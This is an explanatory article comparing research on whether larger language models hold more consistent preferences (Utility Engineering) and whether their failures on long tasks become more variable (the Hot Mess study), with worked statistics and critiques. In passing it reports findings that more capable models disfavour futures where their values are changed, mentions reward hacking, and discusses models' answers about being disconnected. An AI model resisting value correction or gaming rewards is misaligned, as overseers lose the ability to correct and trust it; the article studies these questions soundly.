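# Why larger AI models show more consistent preferences and, on some tasks, less consistent failures

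## Two findings that seem to conflict

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a vast amount of it. Developers build these models in many sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Larger models generally score better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether they also choose and act more consistently, as if they had settled aims.

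Most of the argument is based on two studies. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices fit a single ranking more closely. Contradictory sets of choices also became rarer with size, falling below 1% of those sampled in the largest models. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks many times and found that the longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its errors that came from differences between attempts rather than from one repeated mistake. In some settings, this share was also larger for larger models.

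One study seems to show models becoming agents with stable preferences, while the other seems to show them failing in unpredictable ways. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two studies and describes the link between coherence and capability as disputed. The extent of the dispute depends on what "consistent" means in each study, and the two meanings are quite different.

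### Preferences, rankings and utility functions

Someone who prefers coffee to tea and tea to orange juice can rank all three drinks if they also prefer coffee to juice. This condition is called transitivity. If they instead prefer juice to coffee, their preferences violate transitivity and form a cycle.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the "money pump", a standard philosophical argument that cyclic preferences are irrational. Suppose a person holding a coffee prefers juice to coffee, tea to juice, and coffee to tea, and pays ten cents for each swap. After trading for juice, then tea, then coffee, the person has the same coffee and thirty cents less, despite having agreed to every trade.

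A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with a higher number for the preferred outcome in any pair. Coffee, tea and juice could get 3, 2 and 1, or 50, 2 and 1, because only the order of the numbers matters at this stage. No numbers fit the cycle, because coffee's number would have to be higher than itself. For any finite set of outcomes, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are transitive and complete. Preferences are complete if the person can compare every pair of outcomes, even if some are tied.

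Measuring how much a person prefers one drink to another requires gambles. If the person is indifferent between a guaranteed cup of tea and a ticket with a three-quarters chance of coffee and a one-quarter chance of juice, then tea is three quarters of the way up their scale from juice to coffee.

The preference study mostly used forced choices, in which the model has to answer "A" or "B", so it gives an answer for every pair whether or not it has anything like a view. Its answers can also vary between tries. Because a model might pick coffee over tea eight times out of ten, Mazeika and colleagues worked with the probability of each choice and looked for the scores that best predict the choices. The utility fit is the accuracy of those predictions.

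Preference consistency also has to be compared with chance. A model that chose at random between each pair of three drinks would avoid a cycle three times out of four, because only two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Even a perfect fit to a utility function would not show that a model cares about anything, since a model that always picked the option earlier in the alphabet would fit perfectly too.

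### Bias and variance

The error study borrows the terms "bias" and "variance" from statistics. A clock that is always ten minutes slow has an error that is all bias, because its average reading is wrong by that amount. If a clock is equally likely to be ten minutes fast or ten minutes slow each time someone looks, its average is right and its error is all variance, which comes from the readings differing among themselves. The first clock's owner can learn to add ten minutes, while the second's can only take several readings and average them.

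If one squares the errors before averaging them, the total splits exactly in two:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Hägele and colleagues define error incoherence as variance divided by error. The slow clock scores 0 and the erratic clock scores 1.

Error incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise even as a clock becomes more accurate and steadier. Suppose a clock averages eight minutes slow, with a typical scatter (standard deviation) of six minutes around that average. Its squared bias is 64 and its variance is 36, so its error is 100 and its error incoherence is 0.36. A repair then reduces the average to one minute slow and the scatter to three minutes. The squared bias is now 1 and the variance 9, so the error falls to 10 but the error incoherence rises to 0.9. Similarly, in parts of the error study, larger models make less error overall, but variance accounts for more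 of the error that remains.

The two studies also differ in whether their tasks have right answers. Measuring bias, unlike measuring scatter, requires one. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate this with shooting targets seen from the back, where the spread of the bullet holes is visible but their distance from the bull's-eye is not. The error study therefore relies mainly on tasks with a known answer or a test that the finished work must pass. A choice between coffee and tea has no right answer, so the preference study can measure only whether a model's choices agree with one another.

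### Larger models, harder tasks and longer tasks

Model size, task difficulty and task length are easy to confuse because they tend to increase together. Developers give their most capable models the hardest jobs, and hard jobs usually take many steps. But each can change without the others. Size describes the model and is an imperfect measure of its capability. A task's difficulty is reflected in how often a model fails at it, and its length is the number of steps it takes. For example, adding up two hundred receipts takes many steps but is easy, and a chess puzzle can be very hard even if the solution is a single move.

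*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) counts a task as long when the outcome depends on keeping track of earlier steps, or on recovering from mistakes, across repeated interactions, rather than when it passes a fixed number of steps. The paper also separates the steps a task requires from the steps a run (one complete attempt) actually takes. Repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty, so a long run may result from failures as much as cause them.

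The error study's main analysis sorts questions by how long models reasoned about them, which, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, also sorts them by difficulty. They therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts still showed higher error incoherence, although accuracy was about the same. This is good evidence that question difficulty does not fully explain the difference, but it does not establish whether longer reasoning causes the incoherence or whether attempts that go wrong tend to run longer.

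Another approach is to keep every step simple and add more steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) did this and found that larger models could carry out more turns. This is a clear gain on long tasks, but a model could get further and still fail differently each time.

### Two older predictions

The studies attract attention partly because each seems to bear out an older prediction. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that self-improving AI systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions and try to approximate "rational economic behavior". The transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) explains why. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. Rivals and natural selection create pressure to fix such flaws only when somebody is already exploiting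 them. An AI system able to examine and rewrite itself would have a reason to remove every flaw it had the resources to fix, including those nobody had yet exploited. At the limit of that process, it would behave as a rational economic agent.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, predicted the opposite in 2023, that the more intelligent an agent is, the less its behavior will look like the pursuit of one goal. The first evidence for this "hot mess" theory was a survey of opinion, described by Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein. People ranked animals, humans, organizations and machine learning models by intelligence or by coherence, and the entities ranked as smarter were also ranked as less coherent. A critic on the forum LessWrong objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that coherence as the respondents understood it has no bearing on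 how much harm an agent can do.

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the hot mess view. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its state changes step by step as it produces text. Very few such systems steadily pursue a fixed goal, and a larger model has more ways to drift from one. The reply in the LessWrong critique is that systems able to write grammatical English are just as rare among all possible systems, yet training produces them. This reply seems right as far as it goes, since rarity shows that making a system pursue a goal coherently takes work, and AI companies are doing a great deal of that work.

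*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites the preference study as evidence that coherence improves with scale, which is the direction Omohundro expected. The error study is framed as a test of the hot mess theory. Neither study closely matches the theory it is linked to. Omohundro's argument depends on self-modification, and the models in the preference study were not rewriting themselves to remove cycles in their preferences. The hot mess theory is about an agent's behavior in general, while the error study covers only the makeup of its failures.

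### Why it matters which is right

Many long-standing fears about AI assume a system that competently and persistently pursues a goal its makers did not intend. If larger models are acquiring stable preferences, those preferences deserve study in their own right. Mazeika and colleagues conclude this and propose changing a model's utilities directly instead of only training it to give acceptable answers.

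If failures are mostly variance, the danger looks more like an industrial accident. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. The remedies also differ. Testing can reveal a consistent fault, which is then predictable. Combining several attempts reduces scattered faults, but that helps little when an action cannot be undone. Hägele and colleagues still treat wrong goals as a concern. They want relatively more attention paid to goals that developers train into models by mistake, and to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure without doing what it was meant to measure.

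### How firm the second finding is

The error study's evidence is much stronger for task length than for model size. Hägele and colleagues call the result for long tasks their most robust finding and describe the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent. Larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be more incoherent, but that trend was noisy.

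One of the study's authors defended the size result in the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, noting that two of three experimental settings showed a robust positive link between intelligence and error incoherence. These were the opinion survey and a set of small models built to imitate a mathematical procedure. The third, which used ordinary language models, gave the mixed result. Graham and colleagues raised a more basic worry by reanalyzing the study's multiple-choice data with four other measures of consistency. In every model family they examined, the largest model was more consistent than the smallest on all four.

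It would be a mistake, then, to set "larger models have more coherent preferences" against "larger models are less coherent" as though the evidence for each were equally good. The harder puzzle is why models whose choices fit a ranking so well should fail in such varied ways when a task runs long. The main candidate explanations are these:

- **Preference tests overstate consistency.** Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, varied the outcomes on offer and found models less coherent than earlier work had suggested.
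- **The two measures describe different things.** A person can rank coffee above tea every day of the year and still ruin the coffee in a new way each morning.
- **Single choices are consistent and long runs are not,** because small deviations build up over many steps.
- **Stated preferences do not govern action.** *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes earlier research in which models' behavior often departed from the values they reported.
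- **Failures on long tasks serve a consistent aim after all,** such as getting a high score by any available means, and only look scattered.

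## How choices between outcomes grow more consistent with scale

Mazeika and colleagues drew up 500 outcomes, each a short description of something that could be true of the world. They range from trivial to enormous and include "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty, an asteroid devastating the Earth, the model becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. Outcomes this varied are harder to rank without contradiction than sums of money.

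The researchers tested 23 chat models on these outcomes, 18 open and five commercial, although an appendix lists 33 models as the set used in most of the experiments. The open models range from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the commercial ones include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Collecting the choices

The researchers showed each model two outcomes, labeled Option A and Option B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and required a one-letter answer. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. If one option is a kayak and a model picks it in 16 of the 20 replies, its recorded preference for the kayak is 80%.

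Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so asking about all of them would take about 2.5 million replies per model. Covering every pair is practical with fewer outcomes. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which reuses the method, covers all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, with ten replies per pair. Mazeika and colleagues instead asked about 8,965 pairs per model, about 7% of the 124,750, and used earlier answers to choose later pairs. They started with random pairs in which every outcome appeared twice, and fitted provisional scores. They then asked about up to 500 untested pairs whose outcomes had similar scores and had appeared in few comparisons, refitted the scores and repeated the process.

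A model's choices reveal more about its preferences when it values the two outcomes almost equally than when one is obviously better. However, the NeurIPS conference version of the paper specifies testing the finished scores on random pairs that were not used to fit them. Many random pairs are easy, so a model can do well on this test while choosing inconsistently between outcomes it values almost equally.

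### From choices to scores

To turn replies into scores, the study uses a Thurstonian model, a tool that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone developed in the 1920s to analyze human comparisons. It treats the utility of an outcome as a quantity that wobbles around an average. In symbols, the utility U of an outcome o follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ²:

U(o) ~ N(μ(o), σ²(o))

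When a model compares outcomes x and y, the Thurstonian model draws one value for each and predicts that the higher value wins. If the draws are independent, the chance that x wins is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose the mean for a kayak is 1 higher than the mean for a coffee mug, and each has a standard deviation σ of 0.7. The variances are 0.49 each and add up to 0.98, whose square root is about 0.99. Dividing the gap of 1 by 0.99 gives 1.01, and about 84% of a standard bell curve lies below that point, so the model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time. With a gap of 2 it would choose the kayak 98% of the time, and with no gap, half the time. A larger σ makes the choices less consistent. If each σ were 2, a gap of 1 would lead the model to choose the kayak only 64% of the time.

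A computer adjusts each outcome's mean and variance (1,000 numbers for 500 outcomes) until the predicted percentages match the recorded ones as closely as possible. The utility fit is the share of held-out pairs in which the model more often chose the outcome with the higher mean. This score ignores the strength of the preference, so a prediction that the model will choose the kayak 84% of the time counts as correct whether the model actually chose it 55% of the time or every time.

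The formula always predicts a majority for the outcome with the higher mean, so its predicted majorities can never form a cycle. If a model's real majorities form a cycle among three outcomes, the scores must get at least one of the three pairs wrong. The formula also assumes a single ranking with independent noise added. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) rejected that assumption for seven open models.

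### Decisiveness, cycles and fit

Larger models were more decisive. Mazeika and colleagues measured decisiveness as the share of replies that went to the outcome the model chose more often, averaged over all the pairs they asked about. GPT-4o averaged 90.3%. A program that answered "A" or "B" at random scored 58.7%, above 50% because 20 random answers seldom split evenly.

The researchers treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but it is only a proxy because a forced choice always yields an answer. They acknowledge that decisive answers could still be arranged at random. For example, a model could, with complete confidence, choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

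Mazeika and colleagues checked this consistency by sampling outcomes three at a time and looking for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The rate of cycles fell as models became more capable, to under 1% in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. The conference version adds exact figures that work out to about 2.5% for GPT-4o and 33% for the random program. GPT-4o was among the most capable models in the study, so the rate was not below 1% for all of the leading models.

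The 33% is odd because coin flips would give 25%, whether one counts cycles in majority choices or in single replies. The paper does not explain the difference. The main text refers readers to an appendix for the counting method, but in both versions of the paper that appendix covers other things. The method affects how to interpret GPT-4o's 2.5%. If three outcomes had means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.7, an agent that followed the Thurstonian model exactly would have no cycles in its majority choices. But if one counted a single reply for each pair, noise alone would produce cycles in about 4% of the triples. The 2.5% could therefore reflect a perfectly consistent ranking with slightly noisy replies, or a small number of real contradictions. The drop from the random program to GPT-4o is large in either case.

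A later paper, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), applies the same approach to a different bank of 500 items. It averages the cycle rate over 1,000 triples and more explicitly interprets the result as a measure of how open a model is to exploitation, as in the money pump.

Utility functions also fit the choices of more capable models better. Utility scores fitted to GPT-4o's choices correctly predicted 92.0% of its held-out choices, compared with 50.3% for the random program.

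These three trends are not independent evidence. Suppose a small model has a consistent ranking but chooses the higher-ranked outcome only 55% of the time. In 20 replies, that outcome would fail to win a majority about 41% of the time. The recorded majorities would then show a poor fit and many cycles despite the underlying ranking. Some of the gain in fit and transitivity must therefore come from larger models answering less noisily. This is still a gain in consistency, but a less dramatic one than forming a ranking where none existed.

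### Order effects

GPT-4o answered "A" when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, whichever option came first. When Mazeika and colleagues changed the sum, it chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, in both orders. They interpret the fixed "A" as expressing indifference when the prompt does not allow a tie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" in the same situation. Averaging the answers across both orders turns either habit into a 50% preference for each option.

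Their evidence is that averaging improved the utility fit across a wide range of models. But the same bias toward one letter in every question would produce this pattern too, so the improved fit does not distinguish between the two explanations. Such a bias would determine the answer when a model's preference was weak but not when it was strong, and averaging would cancel it out.

This hardly matters for ranking outcomes, but it matters more for predicting what a model will do, because a real decision presents its options in only one order. Averaging can also make a model look more consistent than it is. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that pooling moral choices across orders and scenarios gave four of five models a consistent ranking. Before pooling, 24 of the five models' 60 sets of choices fitted no single ranking. In the preference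 study, order effects became rarer in larger models, so averaging mostly affects the smaller ones.

Other changes in presentation made little difference. The researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, reworded the question, relabeled the options and placed the questions after long stretches of software engineering material. The new scores correlated strongly with the originals. They report these checks only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so the checks do not show whether the smallest models are equally stable.

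### Looking for utilities inside the models

When a model reads a sentence, each of its layers produces activations, which are lists of numbers that encode the text. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights chosen to predict something. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict each outcome's mean and variance from the model's activations when it read that outcome alone.

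The probe's accuracy increased with size across Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the smallest, even the best layer's probe predicted choices at close to chance. As size increased, accuracy approached that of scores fitted directly to the choices. Because the probe works on one outcome at a time, larger models seem to represent something like how good an outcome is before they have another to compare it with.

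The researchers call this direct evidence that utilities exist inside the models. It is good evidence that the information is there, but a probe cannot show that the model uses it when choosing. The probe could equally be detecting the model's knowledge of what people tend to like. Researchers could test whether the model uses the information by altering the relevant activations and seeing whether its choices change to match.

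### Gambles, consequences and free answers

The Thurstonian model estimates the strength of a preference from how reliably an AI model chooses one outcome over another. Decision theorists usually infer it from choices between gambles. The two methods can give different results, so Mazeika and colleagues checked whether they agreed.

Suppose a model's choices imply a utility of 0.8 for $100 and −0.6 for $0. A gamble with equal chances of each should then have a utility of 0.1, the average of the two. If the model's choices about the gamble imply a utility of 0.4, the error is 0.3. The average error shrank as models became more capable. More capable models also had smaller errors when the prompt gave no probabilities and the model had to supply its own. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the value implied by the utilities of individual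 candidates winning.

This is harder to achieve than a good fit to a ranking, because a model could rank every outcome consistently and still value gambles badly. But part of the trend may simply reflect larger models' greater competence, since a model that does not properly understand "50% chance" will misjudge gambles whatever its preferences are.

The next test concerned instrumental value, the value something has because of what it leads to. The researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or does not. If he works hard, he has a 70% chance of promotion and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving. If he does not, the chances are 20% and 80%. If promotion is worth 1 and burning out is worth −1, working hard should be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and not working hard should be worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

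Mazeika and colleagues found the values for the two endings that best explained a model's utilities for all four situations, and called the remaining mismatch the instrumentality loss. This loss fell as models became more capable. To check whether having two adjustable values for four utilities was enough to produce a fairly good match, the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. The loss was then much larger and did not fall with capability.

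The models' utilities therefore follow how events usually unfold, but it is less clear whether a model values hard work because it leads to promotion. People generally approve of both, so a model that had learned the two attitudes separately would give similar answers.

Finally, the researchers asked open questions instead of offering two options. For example, they asked which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. They then checked whether the answer was the option with the highest utility according to the model's earlier choices. Agreement rose with capability to just over 60% in the largest models, compared with 36.6% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

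Failing to name the top option is not always a serious inconsistency, since the first and second choices may be nearly tied. But the researchers' conclusion that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions goes beyond the evidence. The test shows that two ways of asking a model what it would choose tend to give the same answer, but the choices are hypothetical and have no consequences.

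### What "with scale" means

Most of the study's graphs have MMLU score, rather than model size, on the horizontal axis. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The table gives the correlation between a model's MMLU score and each measure, where 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

| Measure in the study by Mazeika and colleagues | Correlation with MMLU score |
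|---|---|
| Decisiveness | 0.87 |
| Frequency of cycles (logarithm) | −0.79 |
| Utility fit on held-out pairs | 0.76 |
| Error on gambles with stated probabilities | −0.87 |
| Error on gambles with unstated probabilities | −0.68 |
| Instrumentality loss | −0.56 |
| Free answers that match the top-ranked option | 0.87 |

Preferences become more consistent on every measure as MMLU scores rise, and most of the correlations are strong. The correlation with instrumental value is the weakest. MMLU scores account for about 31% of the variation in it (0.56 squared), compared with about 57% for utility fit.

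The correlations pool models from several developers. A higher-scoring model tends to be larger, but it may also be newer, have better training data and have had more training as an assistant. The extra assistant training could matter a good deal. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* points out that developers also train directly for consistency, teaching models to behave the same way when prompts differ only in an irrelevant cue. A correlation across finished models cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of such training. A separate trend within each model family would be a cleaner test, and the set includes families with a wide range of sizes, such as seven Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

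Both MMLU and the preference test also require a model to read labeled options and reply with the letter of the one it chooses. A weak model that mixes up the letters will score badly on MMLU and appear to have incoherent preferences. This probably explains some of the correlation for decisiveness, cycles and fit. It cannot easily explain the free-text result, where the model writes out its answer, although the researchers still compare that answer with a ranking derived from letters.

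These caveats don't make the trend spurious. It is reasonable to use the correlation to predict that next year's more capable model will give more consistent answers, but it is weak evidence that adding parameters alone creates preferences.

### Later models and other kinds of choice

Later work has extended the method to other outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), the closest replication, fitted Thurstonian scores to models' choices within four domains. One domain was policies, and the other three were numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, animal species or country. Each domain had 136 to 168 outcomes, and the researchers held out 5% of the pairs for testing. They also checked whether the scores rose with the number of lives saved within each group.

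Such outcomes should be easier to fit well than the original 500, which had far less built-in order. Many of these outcomes differ only in the number of lives saved, and a model needs little more than arithmetic to prefer saving more members of the same group.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group of researchers, asked models to choose between experiences, using transcripts of conversations that ranged from clerical work to attempts to break the model's safety rules. According to a review of that work, *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), coherence again appeared to rise with scale. More capable models' reports of how they felt also agreed more closely with their choices between experiences. The correlation between reports and choices was moderate, averaging 0.47 across 42 models.

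*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a survey of work on AI systems as shoppers, describes a study in which larger and newer models also had more consistent preferences than smaller and older ones. Consistency involves more than transitivity. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which studies choices between investment portfolios, sets out six measures of consistency. One is whether a model's relative preference between two options stays the same when more options are added. For example, a shopper with transitive preferences among coffee, tea and juice might still switch from coffee to tea because the café has added lemonade.

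*AI Revealed Preferences* reports that more capable models choose more coherently even when they have to perform the tasks they pick, not just answer hypothetical questions. But how consistent a model looks depends on the test. A stricter test in *Incoherent Values?* exposed contradictions that simple choices between pairs had not.

### From a ranking to goals

Mazeika and colleagues argue from these results that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense, and that AIs are acquiring goals of their own. In the first version of their paper, they concluded that the results suggested "genuine internal utilities"; they dropped "genuine" from the conference version. Their organization, the Center for AI Safety, went further in a newsletter, *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, and described models as "optimizing for internally learned values".

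The researchers' case that models have goals rests partly on which outcomes the models prefer. More capable models gave lower rankings to futures in which their own preferences, especially the strongest ones, had reversed. The researchers read this as a sign that these models are less willing to accept changes to their values, but note that it does not show current models actively resisting such changes. But more capable models were also more averse to outcomes that would give them coercive power, and their liking for other kinds of power hardly changed with capability.

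The rankings of different models also became more alike as capability rose. The researchers suggest that overlapping training data is the cause, which seems likely. That explanation also supports a more modest reading of the whole study, that larger models have learned more accurately how people in general rank outcomes and draw on that knowledge when prompted for a preference. A language model has no use for a kayak, so if it consistently ranks a kayak above a coffee mug, the most natural explanation is that people rank them that way.

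Mazeika and colleagues reply that the origin of a ranking does not determine how a system uses it. People also absorb many of their values from those around them and still act on them. They are right that learned values can be real values. But a model's ranking reflects real values only if it influences what the model does when pursuing a task, and their experiments consist almost entirely of asking models what they would prefer.

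## How failures vary on long and hard tasks

The choices in the preference study had no right or wrong answers. To study failure, Hägele and colleagues gave models questions with known answers and software bugs to fix, repeated each task about 30 times, and compared the failures. In the summer of 2025, they tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and models of up to 32 billion parameters from the open Qwen3 family. All of these are reasoning models, which write out their working, often at great length, before they answer.

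### The tests

Two of the tests are multiple-choice exams. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search. MMLU is the general knowledge exam that Mazeika and colleagues used to measure capability, and the researchers took 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects. Each prompt began with a few other exam questions and their answers. The researchers drew ten random sets of these examples and had the model answer each question three times with each set. The 30 answers to a question can therefore vary because of chance in the model's word choices and because of irrelevant changes to the prompt.

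The third test, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks based on real problems reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A model works at a bare command line for up to an hour or 250 messages. Unit tests, small programs that each check one behavior of the code, then show which parts of the repair work. Each model attempts every task 30 times, for a total of 15,000 runs.

The last test is a set of safety questions from the human-written part of a collection called Model-Written Evals. The questions ask, for example, whether a model would accept a change to its objectives, and each has an answer that counts as safe. The researchers also asked these questions without the answer options. They could not measure bias in that format, so they converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and measured how widely the 30 embeddings were spread.

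Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model many times and comparing the results. Here the model is fixed and only the attempts differ, so "bias" means the error in the model's average answer to one question.

In the main results, Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models answered exam questions by stating a probability for each option instead of picking a letter. This let them express doubt without changing their answer between attempts, and a model that answered "50–50" every time would have no variance. Hägele and colleagues report the same pattern when these models had to pick a letter, as Qwen3 did throughout.

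### What the score measures

Hägele and colleagues add up the variance on every question and divide it by the total error:

Error incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

The simplest case is a question with two options. Score each attempt 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, and let p be the fraction of attempts that are wrong. The average score is p, so the squared bias is p². Squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing, so the average squared error is p. Variance makes up the difference, p − p², which equals p(1 − p). The variance share on that question is therefore

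p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p

If a model improves from being wrong 80% of the time to being wrong 20% of the time, the share of its error due to variance rises from 20% to 80%. The variance itself stays at 0.16, so the model has not become more erratic. The share rises because squared bias falls from 0.64 to 0.04.

Over many questions, the share becomes

Error incoherence = 1 − Σp² / Σp

The formula gives the chance that the model would succeed if it retried the question from a randomly chosen failed attempt.

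Error incoherence depends on how the errors are distributed across questions as well as on how many there are. Suppose two models each answer the same ten questions repeatedly and are wrong on 20% of attempts. The first gets each question wrong one time in five, so its error incoherence is 80%. The second always solves eight of the questions and always misses the other two, so its error incoherence is 0. The same applies to the SWE-bench score, because each unit test either passes or fails.

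For the exams, the researchers mainly used log loss, another measure of error, which penalizes an answer according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct option. Graham and colleagues worked out how log loss behaves when every attempt is a single letter. If the model's most common answer is right, almost all of its error counts as variance, however rarely it errs. If the most common answer is wrong, the variance share is roughly the number of attempts that differ from that answer divided by the number that are wrong. The table compares the two measures on a two-option question.

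| Attempts that are wrong | Variance share, squared error | Variance share, log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 11% |
| 80% | 20% | 25% |
| 60% | 40% | 67% |
| 40% | 60% | about 100% |
| 20% | 80% | about 100% |
| 5% | 95% | about 100% |

A model that is right 95% of the time therefore gets nearly the worst possible score. Graham and colleagues see this as a central flaw in the measure. The score follows from the definition, because the model does not reliably repeat its few errors. But a high score does not mean that a model is erratic overall.

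Hägele and colleagues repeated their exam analyses with squared error and found similar patterns.

### Longer reasoning and more actions

The main analysis sorts the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, divides them into equal groups and calculates the error incoherence of each group. On GPQA, error incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model family. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions. Of the models tested there, o3-mini started with the lowest error incoherence and had the steepest rise, while o4-mini started higher and rose more slowly.

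On GPQA, larger Qwen3 models answered more questions correctly, but at any given reasoning length, error incoherence was nearly the same across sizes. When Hägele and colleagues regressed incoherence on both reasoning length and model size, length was a much better predictor on both exams.

Mistakes can be bias as well as variance. A model with a false belief about chemistry will get the same question wrong in the same way every time. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong critique, overlooked this when they called the length result trivial, arguing that harder tasks lead to more mistakes and that mistakes are variance.

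The arithmetic also counts against the commenter's argument. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longer. If the only difference were that a model missed each of those questions 50% of the time instead of 20%, the variance share on a two-option question would fall from 80% to 50%. The share rose, so the pattern of errors must have changed as well as the number. For example, a model might always solve nine out of ten easy questions and always miss the tenth, which gives a share of 0. On ten hard questions it might succeed half the time on each, which gives a share of 50% and five times as many errors. With four options, wrong answers can also vary among the three wrong letters, which raises the share further.

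Faulty answer keys could produce some of this pattern. Hägele and colleagues assume that the keys contain no mistakes. If the key to a question is wrong, a model that gives the true answer every time is scored as having an error that is all bias. Such questions would lower the variance share most in the easy groups, where there are few other errors. The same problem could arise in SWE-bench if a unit test rejects repairs that work. Scoring mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole rise, since it appeared in such different tests, but an analysis that left out doubtful questions would be more convincing.

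The results on the safety questions are weaker. Hägele and colleagues left out the multiple-choice sets that showed no noticeable trend, so readers cannot tell from the remaining sets how common the trend is. But they published every set of open-ended questions, and in those the spread of the embeddings increased with the length of reasoning, with a few exceptions.

They also reproduce Sonnet 4's answers to a question about being disconnected, in which the model switches between the two options on almost every attempt. They chose this example because it was among the most variable. Graham and colleagues point out that even a perfectly consistent agent can give different answers if a question is ambiguous or it has no preference between the options. Both explanations are plausible for this question, but much less so for a physics problem.

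### Long attempts at the same question

Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. They split the attempts at each GPQA question at the median reasoning length, and the attempts at each SWE-bench task at the median number of actions. In both tests, the longer half had substantially higher error incoherence, but accuracy differed little. Each half contains only about 15 attempts, which is few for estimating variance, but this affects both halves alike.

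Users can also set a reasoning budget, which makes a model reason more or less. Larger budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Error incoherence differed much more between naturally long and short attempts, and it was higher in the long ones.

Both results make sense if longer reasoning is partly a sign that the model is having difficulty, since a model having difficulty is more likely to reach a different outcome next time. The budget experiment is the only part of the study of these models in which the researchers deliberately changed the length of reasoning, and it does not support the idea that extra reasoning makes errors less consistent. It isn't decisive, because the companies do not disclose how the budgets work.

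Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help because they give a model more room to backtrack and correct itself. They looked for signs of this by counting how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait", a word that often marks backtracking. On GPQA, how often it wrote "Wait" had no clear relation to error incoherence. On MMLU, error incoherence was higher when it wrote "Wait" more often, the opposite of what successful self-correction would produce.

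Another possible explanation is that the pattern comes from the questions rather than the models. A short argument might plausibly support only one or two of the four options, while a long one can be made to support any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more, whatever model produced them.

Equal accuracy does not rule this out. Suppose a model is wrong half the time on a question with four options. Variance makes up 50% of its squared error if it always picks the same wrong option when it is wrong, and 67% if it divides its wrong answers evenly among the three wrong options. This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions about models from the GPQA comparison.

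It applies less well to SWE-bench. A unit test has only two outcomes, so failures cannot scatter across more wrong options. If longer runs fail about as many tests as shorter ones but have a higher variance share, their failures must be spread more evenly over the tests, with fewer tests that fail every time. There may still be more ways to go wrong in a long repair than in a short one, but that is close to the researchers' original claim.

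### Larger models on easy and hard questions

To study model size, Hägele and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions into groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Errors fell with model size in every group, and fell fastest on the hardest questions.

As models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in every group. Variance fell quickly on the easy questions but much more slowly on the hardest ones, so its share of the error fell on the easy questions and stayed flat or rose noisily on the hardest. The pattern on GPQA was similar.

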